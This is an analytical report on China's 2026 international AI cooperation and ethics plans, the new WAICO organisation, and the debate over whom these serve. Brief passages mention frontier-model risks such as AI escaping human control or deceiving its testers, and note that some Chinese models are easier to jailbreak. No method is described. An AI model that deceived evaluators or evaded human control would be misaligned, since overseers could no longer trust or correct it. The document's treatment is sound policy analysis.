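The Chinese text on misuse distinguishes between 误用, using AI wrongly, and 滥用, abusing it. A doctor who relies on a chatbot for a disease it was never tested on is using it wrongly, while a fraudster who clones a voice to ask for money is abusing it. Clear instructions and training help with wrong use, while abuse calls for identity checks, monitoring and criminal law. The plan lists none of these measures. Abuse is especially hard to prevent with open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor or switch off downloaded copies. The third action encourages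 countries to share such models, and the safety guidelines it proposes are the plan's only specific response to this problem.

The research aims are more modest and probably easier to pursue. Explainability means being able to say why a model gave a particular answer. Transparency is about what the developer discloses, such as the model's training data, test results and known weaknesses. A bank could have full documentation for a model and still not know why the model rejected a particular borrower. Scientists from rival countries can work on such problems together without exchanging their best models. But the text only calls for efforts to "study" (研究) improvements, not for developers to explain decisions or publish anything.

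The action does not mention the most serious risks of frontier models (the most capable models at any given time), such as escaping human control, deceiving their testers or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Nor does it propose testing before release, a level of capability at which developers should stop, or a duty to report serious incidents. Military AI is also absent, as it was from the 2025 plan.

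The NDRC very likely knew about these risks. Xi said the same morning that AI must always remain under human control, and TC260 had listed loss of control in both versions of its safety framework. Yet the plan offers little to governments worried about dangerous frontier models. The NDRC may have left the subject to other agencies because its own work is economic. It may also have wanted a text that appealed to developing countries, many of which are more concerned about access to AI.

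### 8. AI for good

The final action combines ethics with development aid. Its ethical principles are openness and transparency, privacy and security, and AI that is "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信). The NDRC and its partners want a shared system of ethical norms and, roughly translated, a "warmer" intelligent society (更有温度的智能社会).

They also want to eliminate "racism, discrimination and other forms of algorithmic bias". Developers usually look for bias by comparing a system's error rates across groups. If a screening model misses more cancers in African women than in Chinese women, they can train it on more images from African patients and test it again. Eliminating all bias is not realistic, partly because definitions of fairness can conflict. For example, a lender that applies the same credit standard to every applicant may approve one group at a higher rate than another.

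The development part promises "public scientific products" (公共科学产品) for the Global South, in support of the UN's 2030 goals. Zhejiang Lab's earth-science project fits this description well. The lab is building a service called OneEarth on top of GeoGPT and plans to open it to more research institutions and companies. UNESCO has accepted the GeoGPT program into its decade of science for sustainable development, where it will focus on clean water, clean energy, infrastructure and cities that can withstand disasters. 浙江日报 also lists energy and mineral exploration among OneEarth's uses. A developing country might welcome help finding minerals but would want to know who else could see the results.

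### Changes from the 2025 plan

Most of the eight actions are shorter versions of points in the 2025 plan. The table uses the original numbers of those points.

| Action | Closest points in 2025 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data supply | 6 | Adds cross-border trusted data spaces; drops the idea of a global data-sharing platform |
| Affordable computing | 4, 7 | Offers computing services to developing countries; drops water use, low-power chips and common efficiency standards |
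| Open-source sharing | 5 | Drops the limit to "non-sensitive" resources |
| Applications | 3, 9 | Adds AI agents |
| Talent | 12, 13 | Adds the effects of AI on jobs |
| Rules and standards | 8 | Little change |
| Safety governance | 10 | Drops risk testing, risk grading and the tracing of misuse |
| AI for good | None | Gives ethics an action of its own |

The 2026 plan adds agents, reflecting how widely companies began to use them over the previous year. It also brings back employment, which the 2024 Shanghai Declaration covered but the 2025 plan left out.

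The safety action lost the most content. Risk grading is now part of the ethics plan, so the NDRC may have left it out to avoid duplication. The cooperation plan also drops the proposal, in the twelfth point from 2025, that countries recognize each other's safety assessments. This was one of that year's more practical ideas and would have fitted easily into the sixth action.

The UN is also less prominent. The cooperation plan has no counterpart to the eleventh point of the 2025 plan, on the Global Digital Compact. The 2025 preamble, in Sinocism's translation, also warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and presents global cooperation as a way to fulfill the Compact, whereas the cooperation plan begins directly with cross-border data. It also omits the earlier aim of removing technology barriers, although Xi complained about restrictions in his speech that day.

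### How specific the text is

The verbs suggest how firm each commitment is. The strongest are "build and operate" (建设运营), for the data spaces, and "provide" (提供), for the computing services. Elsewhere the NDRC and its partners mostly "promote", "support", "encourage" or "study". Several actions end with a goal too general to check, such as creating "a good environment" for global AI development.

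Outsiders could still check a few results, such as whether a cross-border data space opens, whether several countries accept a skills certificate, and whether a set of open-source safety guidelines appears. But the text sets no minimum. One data space with one partner would satisfy the first action, and a single discounted contract could count as computing services for developing countries. Without a named agency for each action, it would also be hard to know whom to ask about progress.

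Chinese policy documents are often vaguer about foreign cooperation than about domestic goals, and the cooperation plan is similarly vague. The State Council's AI+ policy, for example, sets domestic targets but says of international work only that the system of open cooperation will keep improving (不断完善) by 2027.

The weather agency has been more precise, publishing numbers for training places and scholarships and a delivery date for Djibouti's new system. But it has its own product, staff and foreign partners. The NDRC mainly coordinates the work of others, and it may have left the numbers to the ministries and companies that would have to pay. If so, their later programs will be a better guide to the plan's value than its text.

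### Xi's proposals and WAICO's work

Chinese officials and experts present the plan as putting ideas into practice. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation center under the NDRC, told China News Service that the plan was a key way to turn a consensus on AI cooperation into results, and pointed to the shortage of computing infrastructure in developing countries. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the plan the "substantive implementation" of the four-point proposal in Xi's speech (Global Times).

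Much of the content matches the speech. In the Chinese text from 人民日报 (2026), Xi's first point encourages open source, sharing and the use of AI in industry, the subjects of the third and fourth actions. His second point, on risk, corresponds to the seventh action. The sixth repeats, almost word for word, his call to align strategies, rules and standards. His third point, on protecting the diversity of civilizations, has almost no counterpart in the plan except the multilingual corpora.

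It is still generous to call the plan an "implementation" of the speech. Chinese media published the full plan around 12:40 on the day of the speech, so officials must have written the two texts at the same time. More importantly, the plan contains none of the speech's measurable promises, although the training places would fit under the fifth action and the regional application centers under the fourth.

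Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, instead reads the plan as a to-do list for the new organization WAICO. The timing and some of the content support this reading. WAICO's announced priorities include training, open-source projects and matching countries that need AI with suppliers, all of which appear in the plan. The sixth action also needs a place where governments can meet regularly to discuss standards, and WAICO could provide one.

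Other parts of the plan fit WAICO less well. Its priorities do not mention cross-border data spaces or green data centers, which would require large investments and changes to national data laws. A new secretariat is unlikely to manage either soon. China can also carry out much of the plan without WAICO, as it already does with MAZU, and countries outside the organization can take part.

The NDRC may have left WAICO out because the organization was not yet operating and a Chinese ministry cannot legally assign work to an international body that has its own Council. The other members would have to agree before the plan could become WAICO's program, and they might prefer different actions. For example, a government that joined mainly to get affordable compute could ask for the amounts and prices that the NDRC did not specify.

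## The international ethics plan

Xinhua published a short summary of the ethics plan, by 周 and 杨, on 17 July 2026. The full text followed on 22 July, according to *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026), an article from the regulatory news service MLex. The full text is hard to find, and widely available accounts mostly repeat the summary, which names the plan's five directions without explaining them. The details are therefore much less certain than those of the cooperation plan.

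### Authorship

Two accounts suggest that the MIIT's unnamed partners are part of the government. MLex calls them "other government bodies", and Xinhua's Korean service uses a word for ministries (부처) where the Chinese original uses the vaguer "parties". If these accounts are right, the ethics plan may have about as much official backing as the cooperation plan.

Some of the ideas may have come from the ministry's researchers. In *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research institute under the MIIT, proposed deeper international cooperation on governance and wanted China to balance ethics governance with the growth of the AI industry. It also cited companies' demands as one reason to improve the domestic system. This suggests that people close to the ministry were considering similar ideas more than a year before the plan, though it does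 not prove that CCID drafted it.

In Chinese, Xinhua calls the plan an important public good (公共产品) that China provides to the international community. In its English report, Xinhua says only that the drafters had "the global public good in mind". The plan endorses "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", but Xinhua does not mention any foreign government or international organization that helped write it, so other countries' role apparently begins with implementation.

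### The five directions

The plan addresses countries, so each government would have to turn the plan's proposals into rules or advice for companies. Xinhua's summary does not divide the work among governments, developers and deployers (the organizations that put an AI system to use). China's domestic ethics documents use much of the same vocabulary and are the best guide to what the MIIT probably means.

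A government following the plan's advice on lifecycle ethics governance would keep its ethical requirements in force after an AI system is released. The 2021 ethics norms show how duties could differ by role. Under those norms, developers should improve the quality of their data and make their systems easier to audit and trace. Suppliers should monitor quality and prepare for emergencies. Users should learn what a product can and cannot do.

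If a retailer used AI to screen job applications, the developer would record where it got the old applications in the training data and test the system for bias before selling it. The retailer would check the results regularly, because a system that worked well for office jobs might reject good warehouse workers. The government would need the power to examine both companies' records.

**Risk classification and grading.** Governments would choose the risk types and grades. Developers would supply test results and other evidence, and deployers would apply the controls for the relevant grade. CCID's study lists five types of ethical risk: violations of individual rights, discrimination, harm to society, problems of responsibility, and loss of control.

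These differ from the three groups in TC260's domestic safety framework, which mainly sort risks by their source. If the retailer's system learned to reject women from biased data, CCID would file the problem under discrimination, while TC260 would count it as an inherent risk of the technology. Both descriptions are reasonable, but regulators who used different lists would have trouble comparing their records. Xinhua does not say which list, if any, the ethics plan uses.

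MLex adds that the plan proposes "differentiated oversight" for AI agents and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot or other physical machine. The two need different safeguards. An agent that books travel could have a spending limit and ask for confirmation before paying. A robot that lifts patients also needs limits on force and speed, and a stop button within reach. A regulator using a single checklist for all AI could easily overlook one set of dangers.

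Under agile governance, regulators could start with guidance or a local trial before passing a law. Developers and deployers would have to report problems early enough for officials to act on them. Under the 2021 norms, users should also report security flaws, gaps in the law and outdated supervision.

Frequent changes can disadvantage small companies, which may not notice that last year's guidance has expired, while large ones can pay lawyers to keep up. Officials can also use the same flexibility to relax a rule under pressure from industry. If regulators published their reasons for each change, outsiders could better judge whether they were responding to changes in the technology or to lobbying.

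**Cooperation along industrial chains.** With some encouragement from the government, the companies behind an AI product would agree on who handles which risk. In the hiring example, one company may have supplied the old applications, a second trained the general model, and a third turned it into a screening tool. The contracts could make the first company responsible for the legality of the data, the third for testing the finished tool, and the retailer for hearing complaints from rejected applicants. The developer of an open-weight model often has no contract with the companies that use it, and in those cases this method would not divide the risks between them.

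**The social environment.** This is the vaguest direction. In English, Xinhua calls it "the fostering of a favorable social environment", but the Chinese phrase (社会氛围营造) means only "creating a social atmosphere". Governments would probably promote public education, developers would train their engineers in ethics, and deployers would explain to customers how they use AI. The phrase could also cover publicity to make people more comfortable with AI. Informing people sometimes conflicts with making them comfortable. For example, a newspaper report exposing a discriminatory hiring tool informs the public but reduces its trust in AI.

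### What the MIIT promised to do next

The last part of the summary covers the ministry's own follow-up work. Xinhua lists these promises as the MIIT's next steps, but CADE presents several of them as contents of the plan. The difference affects who is responsible, because the five directions are requests to all governments, while the follow-up is work the MIIT has taken on itself.

*International organizations.* The MIIT will work with "relevant" organizations, which Xinhua does not name, to carry out the plan and encourage dialogue among governments, companies and researchers. Xinhua's Korean version refers to UN-related organizations, but this is probably a translation error, since neither the Chinese nor the English version includes that reference. The International Telecommunication Union would be an obvious partner, because the MIIT already represents China there.

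The ministry promises to focus its capacity building for ethics governance on developing countries. A small country may have only a handful of people qualified to sit on an ethics committee like China's, and some of them may work for the companies under review. Training would help, and neighboring countries could also share a committee. But a course based entirely on China's system would teach officials procedures that might not fit their own countries' laws.

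The MIIT will push companies along the industrial chain to clarify the limits of their powers and duties. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative proposed clear boundaries of responsibility, ethics review and ways of holding people accountable. Xinhua's summary of the 2026 plan mentions neither ethics review nor accountability mechanisms, although the MIIT oversees ethics reviews in China. Contracts that settle which company pays for a mistake do not give the people it injures an easy way to complain.

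*Open-source tools.* This is the most technical promise. The ministry will encourage developers to create and share tools for three purposes:

- **Explainability.** One simple kind of tool changes a single detail of an application and runs the model again. If removing the name of a university lowers the applicant's score sharply, the model depends heavily on it. The test identifies an influence on one decision but does not fully describe how the model works.
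- **Privacy.** Some tools add random noise during training, so that the finished model would be nearly the same without any one person's data. More noise gives better protection but usually makes the model less accurate.
- **Bias correction.** Suppose the training data contain 800 successful male applicants and 200 successful women. A developer can give each woman's record four times the weight, so that the two groups count equally. This corrects the imbalance in numbers, but it does not help if managers wrote unfair assessments of the women.

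The second and third aims can conflict. A developer needs to know applicants' sex or ethnicity to measure bias against them, but privacy rules often discourage companies from collecting this information. A free tool cannot resolve this conflict, so governments would have to say when companies may collect the data and how they must protect it.

The MIIT's March 2026 domestic measures already promote open datasets for ethics review, along with tools for risk assessment and auditing. The ministry could therefore keep part of its promise with fairly little extra work by releasing the same material in English and other languages.

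*Education.* The MIIT will promote ethics teaching in "the national education system", which CADE reasonably takes to mean China's. The Ministry of Education runs Chinese schools, so the MIIT would need its help to change what children learn. The MIIT could start sooner at the seven universities it supervises, several of which train many engineers.

The MIIT also promises to protect the rights and interests of women, children, older people and people with disabilities, and to narrow the digital divide. Under the 2021 norms, which are more practical, suppliers should offer alternatives when people need them. For example, a bank that replaces its branch staff with a chatbot could keep a telephone line for customers who cannot use it.

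### National conditions and common standards

Countries are to act "in light of their national conditions" (结合自身实际), so each can choose its own types of risk, number of grades and threshold for stricter controls.

Governments could treat the same software very differently and all say they were following the ethics plan. For example, the EU has banned software that infers students' emotions from their faces in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Another government could rate the software a moderate risk and let schools buy it if parents agree. A third could decide that it had more urgent problems and not regulate it.

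Officials in one country would then learn very little from a "high-risk" label assigned in another unless they knew how it had been assigned. Xinhua's summary mentions no common threshold, inspections, duty to report or penalty for doing nothing. A government could ignore all five directions and argue that its national conditions required more time.

There is a good case for this flexibility, because the same system can be worth more in one place than in another. Software that reads chest X-rays may save a little time and add some errors in a hospital with several radiologists. In a district with no radiologist, it could find tuberculosis in patients who would otherwise go undiagnosed. A regulator might sensibly accept a higher error rate there, provided a nurse could order a second test.

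Many governments have also had little part in writing the existing rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. If the world adopted strict common grades now, these countries would probably have to accept categories that others designed for richer economies.

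In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing sought broad international consensus through dialogue, on condition that countries fully respect differences in each other's policies and practices. This approach makes agreement easier, particularly between governments that disagree about free speech or police powers. It also protects the Chinese government from foreign objections to its own choices.

The first argument against flexibility is that AI crosses borders. The Advisory Body considered national rules essential but thought the technology also needed a global approach. Suppose a developer in a country with weak rules releases an open-weight model that is good at writing malicious software. Criminals anywhere can download it and attack hospitals in other countries. Those countries can prosecute any criminals they catch, but they had no say in whether the developer tested the model properly, and a strict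 risk grade at home would not have protected them.

Companies may also move risky development to the most lenient country, and governments may weaken their rules to attract the investment. Exporters that follow the rules may have to prepare separate evidence for every market. An interior ministry that tracks protesters with facial recognition has an incentive to grade its own system as low-risk, and national discretion lets it do so.

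Flexibility therefore suits problems that mostly stay within one country, such as software that marks exams badly. It works much worse for dangerous models, cyberattacks and abuses by the state. Governments could keep their own grades for most uses and still agree on a few minimum rules, such as warning each other about serious incidents and testing the most capable models before release. Xinhua's summary includes no such rules.

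### Comparison with UNESCO's Recommendation

The plan covers many of the same topics as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a global text from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. China was among the 193 member states that adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

The ethics plan came from Chinese agencies. For UNESCO's Recommendation, a group of 24 experts prepared the first draft in 2020, UNESCO invited public comments, and government representatives then negotiated the final wording. UNESCO's process was slower, but it makes it harder for a government that dislikes a passage to dismiss the Recommendation as another country's policy.

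| | UNESCO Recommendation | Ethics plan, as summarized by Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Structure | Four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas | Five directions |
| Basis | Human rights and human dignity | Global public good; the UN Pact and Compact |
| Main methods | Ethical impact assessment; readiness assessment | Risk classification and grading; agile governance |
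| Limits on use | Opposes social scoring and mass surveillance | None mentioned |
| Follow-up | Member states report on their progress | The MIIT works with international organizations |

Both texts support privacy, fairness, explainability, education and help for vulnerable groups. UNESCO's principle of "adaptive governance" is close to China's agile governance. The Recommendation also allows for national differences, since states apply it in line with their own constitutions and systems of government.

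Both also cover the whole AI lifecycle, but UNESCO defines it more broadly, from research to dismantling a system, and includes trade and financing. A bank that lends money to a surveillance company could therefore have ethical responsibilities under the Recommendation. China's 2021 norms do not list financing as a separate activity.

The clearest difference in principle is over human rights. Under the Recommendation, governments should use them as the standard for judging an AI system. Xinhua's summary of the ethics plan mentions the "rights and interests" (权益) of particular groups but not human rights, although it cites the Global Digital Compact, which mentions them repeatedly.

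UNESCO's text also goes further in saying that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines. China accepted this wording in 2021, although its police operate one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, many with facial recognition. The Recommendation evidently did not stop them, so a clear principle has limited force without enforcement. Critics can still point to specific wording that the government approved, which they could not do with a general appeal to control risks.

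The methods also differ. Risk grading is mainly about how serious the possible harm is and which controls should follow, while UNESCO's principle of proportionality starts with whether the use of AI is justified at all. If a city wanted to use facial recognition to fine people who drop litter, an assessor might give the system a moderate risk grade and require good data security. Under UNESCO's approach, the city should first ask whether it needs to identify every passer-by to keep the streets clean, and officials could reasonably reject the project before discussing security.

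In UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, officials describe the system's purpose, identify who could gain or lose, consult the people affected, and plan how to prevent harm and handle complaints. China's domestic ethics committees also weigh benefits against risks, but their members are mostly experts, while UNESCO gives affected communities a larger role.

UNESCO's capacity building begins with a readiness assessment, which dozens of countries have used. It examines a country's laws, institutions, education, economy and technical infrastructure to find out what is missing. A country may lack a data protection authority, for example, or have good laws but no engineers who can test a model. The MIIT could save time by using these assessments to design its courses for developing countries. Working with UNESCO would also give the ministry a partner whose principles China has already accepted,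 including those on surveillance.

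## Whom the plans serve: the arguments of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, most commentators on the Shanghai announcements argued mainly about WAICO and Xi's speech, and about whether China's offers would help developing countries or mostly China itself. They paid little attention to the wording of the two plans. Many of their arguments still apply to the plans, because the NDRC and the MIIT propose the same kinds of training, technology sharing and common rules.

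### Seats at the table

Beijing argues that a few rich countries and companies control AI and that everyone else needs a say. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington, cites the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The imbalance is real, since only about 10 percent is left for all other countries, but China is itself one of the few countries with a large share.

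On 17 July a reporter asked Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, how WAICO would relate to the UN's work on AI. According to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he listed the UN agreements that China supports and called WAICO an answer to the Global South. He did not say which tasks would go to WAICO and which to the UN.

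UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed WAICO, but the forum he had in mind for every nation was the UN's own. Readers of Chinese state media may have missed this, because Xinhua ended its quotation from his speech with the line that every nation needs a seat at the table. In the UN text, Guterres went on to say that the table "has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". All 193 UN member states could take part in the Dialogue's first session, along with companies and civil society groups, while WAICO had 38 members in August.

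Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the UN Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. WAICO, by contrast, will have a permanent secretariat. If governments let the UN Dialogue lapse, WAICO is more likely to become the leading institution that Kazakhstan's president thinks it could be.

### State control and human rights

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an international free-expression group, thinks WAICO will mainly help governments control information. His argument appears in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. In his view, Chinese leaders use "true multilateralism" to mean a system in which governments decide and human rights law hardly limits them. He argues that WAICO can promote this idea without replacing any UN body. It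 can bring officials together, train them and set standards until Chinese practices seem normal, and its members can then defend those practices in more influential forums.

Caster points out that China prefers negotiations between governments to events such as the Internet Governance Forum, where rights groups, companies and engineers also take part. A week after the signing, China published a paper on cyber governance for a UN meeting in New York. According to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the paper's central idea is "digital sovereignty", the right of each country to choose its own path in digital technology. The known rules of WAICO also fit Caster's account, since the published descriptions mention no place for rights groups, even as observers.

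Beijing's defense, that sovereignty protects weaker countries from stronger ones, does not help a journalist whose own government uses AI to track her.

It is less certain that China makes other governments more repressive. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Basu (2026) shares much of Caster's view of Beijing's aims but observes that internet shutdowns and website blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, mostly for domestic reasons. Caster himself considers China's bid for leadership more ambitious than effective so far.

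WAICO's training materials would be good evidence, particularly any lessons on monitoring or filtering what people say online. Researchers could also compare members' UN votes on human rights and AI before and after joining, and check whether the votes of similar countries outside WAICO changed in the same way.

### What Beijing means by safety

Xi's promise to keep AI under human control has also led to disagreement. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. At the conference, people close to China's regulators told Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society that safety there mostly means security and control of information. He also found that Chinese labs mostly did not treat the possibility of AI escaping human control as a priority.

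Paul Triolo, who wrote about the same event with Graylin and colleagues, was more impressed. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and described a growing network of Chinese institutes that test advanced models, of which the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most technically capable. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can require companies to submit models for testing before release.

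Both accounts may be accurate, because regulators and safety researchers have different jobs. The value of the help other countries receive depends on which group designs it. A course on keeping chatbots away from forbidden political topics would support the critics' account, while one on preventing cyberattacks or the misuse of biology would be useful almost anywhere.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make these models safer for their many foreign users if it encouraged stricter testing. Several people at the conference told Graylin they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. Nobody has said whether WAICO will work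 on such a standard.

### New projects or old ones

Blablová's main criticism is that WAICO looks like a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She also notes that governance is only one part of WAICO's work.

Xi's promised application centers support her view. Shanghai has hosted a China-BRICS AI center since January 2025, according to Basu, and China also has a center for AI industry with ASEAN. So at least two of the six groupings Xi named already had something similar. Unless Beijing explains how the new centers differ, it could keep part of the promise by renaming existing ones.

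In unattributed remarks, participants in the Brookings discussion were also skeptical, describing the launch of WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a clear set of commitments. They wrongly said it had few African participants; ten of the 29 original signatories are African.

The fullest official reply appeared on 13 August on the front page of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Chen and Gu described Chinese AI at work in several countries. They reported that annual income per hectare on rice-and-prawn farms in Cambodia rose from about $1,000 to more than $3,000, and that a Chinese system at a Thai mine increased efficiency by 16 percent and cut electricity use by 20 percent. These are real benefits if the figures are right, but Thailand had not joined WAICO and neither project needed an international organization, so the examples fit Blablová's argument quite well.

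WAICO could still be useful, because a small ministry might find it easier to apply to one office in Shanghai than to negotiate with a dozen Chinese agencies and companies. It could also work with the UN, where Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable compute. Graylin thinks that China intends to compete with the UN, but that WAICO's work would fit well with the proposed fund. He therefore wants Western countries to take part, for example as observers, rather than boycott it.

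WAICO's first work program and budget should show which view is right. New money, or projects in which several members share the decisions, would count against Blablová's view, while a list of existing Chinese projects under a new name would support it. In October, China published a progress report on its 2024 capacity-building plan, and the foreign ministry took the opportunity to invite more countries to join WAICO (Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026)). Such reports can help settle the question only if they separate new work from old and let the partner countries confirm the results.

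### Votes at the United Nations

Writing in May 2026, two months before the signing, Basu expected China to use WAICO to build a common position among friendly governments and then coordinate that position at the UN. Blablová thinks WAICO could give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN.

Even without WAICO, China had gathered wide support for its 2024 resolution on capacity building. WAICO would add regular meetings where officials could agree on wording well before a vote. Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the UN, enough to influence a negotiation but far from a majority.

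Members may not vote together, however. Basu found that developing countries attend Chinese seminars and use Chinese products without accepting Beijing's whole approach. Many also want human rights protections, and a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyber issues has not won their full agreement. He wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions. That changed with the July signatures, but his broader point still holds, because a government can join an organization for the training and ignore its politics.

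Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees China's aims as more limited. According to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* (India's World, 2026), he thinks China is concentrating on areas where it is strong, such as technical standards and coalitions of developing countries, an approach he calls "selective shaping".

The New York session in May 2027 will be an early test of Basu's prediction, as governments will also review the Global Digital Compact around that time. The prediction will look strong if WAICO members propose the same wording on sovereignty or standards, especially wording they had not used before, and much weaker if Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa continue to take their own positions.

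### Cheap models and weak profits

Chatham House argues that few countries would listen to Beijing's ideas on governance if not for China's AI models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference. It placed behind only two of Anthropic's Claude models in one ranking, and it costs much less to run than the leading American systems. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser at the US Commerce Department, expects much of the world to lean toward Chinese open-weight models as countries seek more control over their own AI.

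The evidence that Chinese models are popular is strong but inconsistent. Chatham House cites nearly one billion total downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, while The Next Web gives three billion in six months, so the sources must be counting different things. Downloads also don't show how many users a model has, since a company's servers may fetch the same model many times. India's World cites actual usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Chinese models there processed 78 percent more text than American ones in the last week of June 2026. That figure excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

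Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, doubts that the strategy pays. Once a company releases a model's weights, any competitor can run the model and sell the service for less. Prices fall toward the cost of computing, and the developer earns little from the model. Fierce competition inside China, known there as *neijuan* or "involution", makes this worse. García Herrero worries that the companies Beijing depends on may become too weak financially to keep competing. She points to falling Chinese technology shares, although share prices can fall for many reasons.

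Part of the answer is in Graylin's findings. Chinese developers earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, but a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Kimi K3 is also so large that many customers will pay someone to run it, though not necessarily Moonshot. The Chinese government may cover some losses. It already owns part of DeepSeek, and investors expect further support. But foreign customers may be less willing to trust a company partly owned by the Chinese state.

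García Herrero asks whether the companies can make money. Published accounts showing whether foreign sales cover the cost of training new models would help answer that. Whether China gains influence is a separate question, and Beijing might accept years of losses for it. The countries using these models have a more urgent concern, which is whether China will keep releasing its best ones. Officials were already considering limits on foreign access during the summer.

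The models may also spread Chinese rules. Blablová thinks norms may spread more through infrastructure and AI models than through documents such as the two plans. Basu gives the example of a Chinese language model that avoids subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people use it. A skilled team can retrain an open-weight model to remove such restrictions, but a small government office may not have the skills or even notice them. Researchers could easily check whether locally adapted models keep these restrictions by asking them the same political questions in several languages. It would take longer to find out whether countries that use Chinese models also copy Chinese regulations.

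### The American alternative

The Trump administration wants other countries to buy the American AI "stack", from chips to the models that run on them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said so at an AI summit in New Delhi in early 2026. According to Basu, the only diplomacy in the administration's AI Action Plan is countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration also opposes working with such bodies on AI frameworks, though a senior State Department official saw some value in coordinating with partners.

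These positions are hard to combine, since the United States can't do much to counter Chinese influence in a meeting it barely attends. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke for the United States. Basu adds that the administration has cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left two international groups that work on digital rights and cyber training.

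Its main alternative is Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Launched in December 2025 | Proposed in July 2025; agreement signed in July 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, not yet in force in August 2026 |
| Main subject | Secure supply chains | Training, technology sharing and standards |
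| Size in August 2026 | 24 or 25 signatories | 38 signatories |
| Money | Three grants planned, of $1 million to $50 million each | Little known |

George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica in an Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, so the dates don't quite fit that description. But competition with the United States may well have encouraged Beijing to finish the agreement quickly.

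In mid-August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter asking countries to choose between Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with it (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The draft was undated and had not yet been sent. The department addressed it to the 35 signatories of a June statement on AI opportunity, although Brookings counts the United States among the 35. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", department officials wrote. They did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

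Lin Jian replied on 19 August that each country had the right to choose its own partners, according to *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Beijing could easily argue this because it had already promised that WAICO members could work with anyone. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer supported Pax Silica but doubted that forcing countries to choose was wise. Many governments already worry about depending on the United States, and President Trump's policies may not last.

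Pax Silica members are supposed to cooperate on export controls, so the United States has reason to worry if a partner also builds data centers with Chinese companies. It has much less reason to worry about a Chinese course on weather warnings, which seems unlikely to threaten the supply of chips.

American technology has also become less dependable for foreign customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Participants in the Brookings discussion said many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that this would not happen again. Others questioned what the group had to offer without a public plan. Blablová thinks such episodes make China look like the steadier partner, though China may limit access too, which weakens the comparison.

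If Washington sends the letter and countries leave WAICO or decline to join, the pressure will have worked. If they stay in both groups and Washington does nothing, the United States will have damaged its credibility for little gain. Large new American investments would be better evidence that Pax Silica offers more than a threat.

### Why governments joined or stayed out

Governments have given surprisingly few public reasons for their decisions, so most of the explanations come from analysts.

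Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both groups. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, apparently through the same minister. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, explains what each side offers. The United States offers investment and advanced chips, and is interested in Kazakhstan's minerals. China is a neighbor and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners, and offers technology to countries that have little of their own. The Kazakh political scientist Zamir Karazhanov doubts that the government will stop working with China, but thinks much depends on how far Washington goes. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described the country as a member of both.

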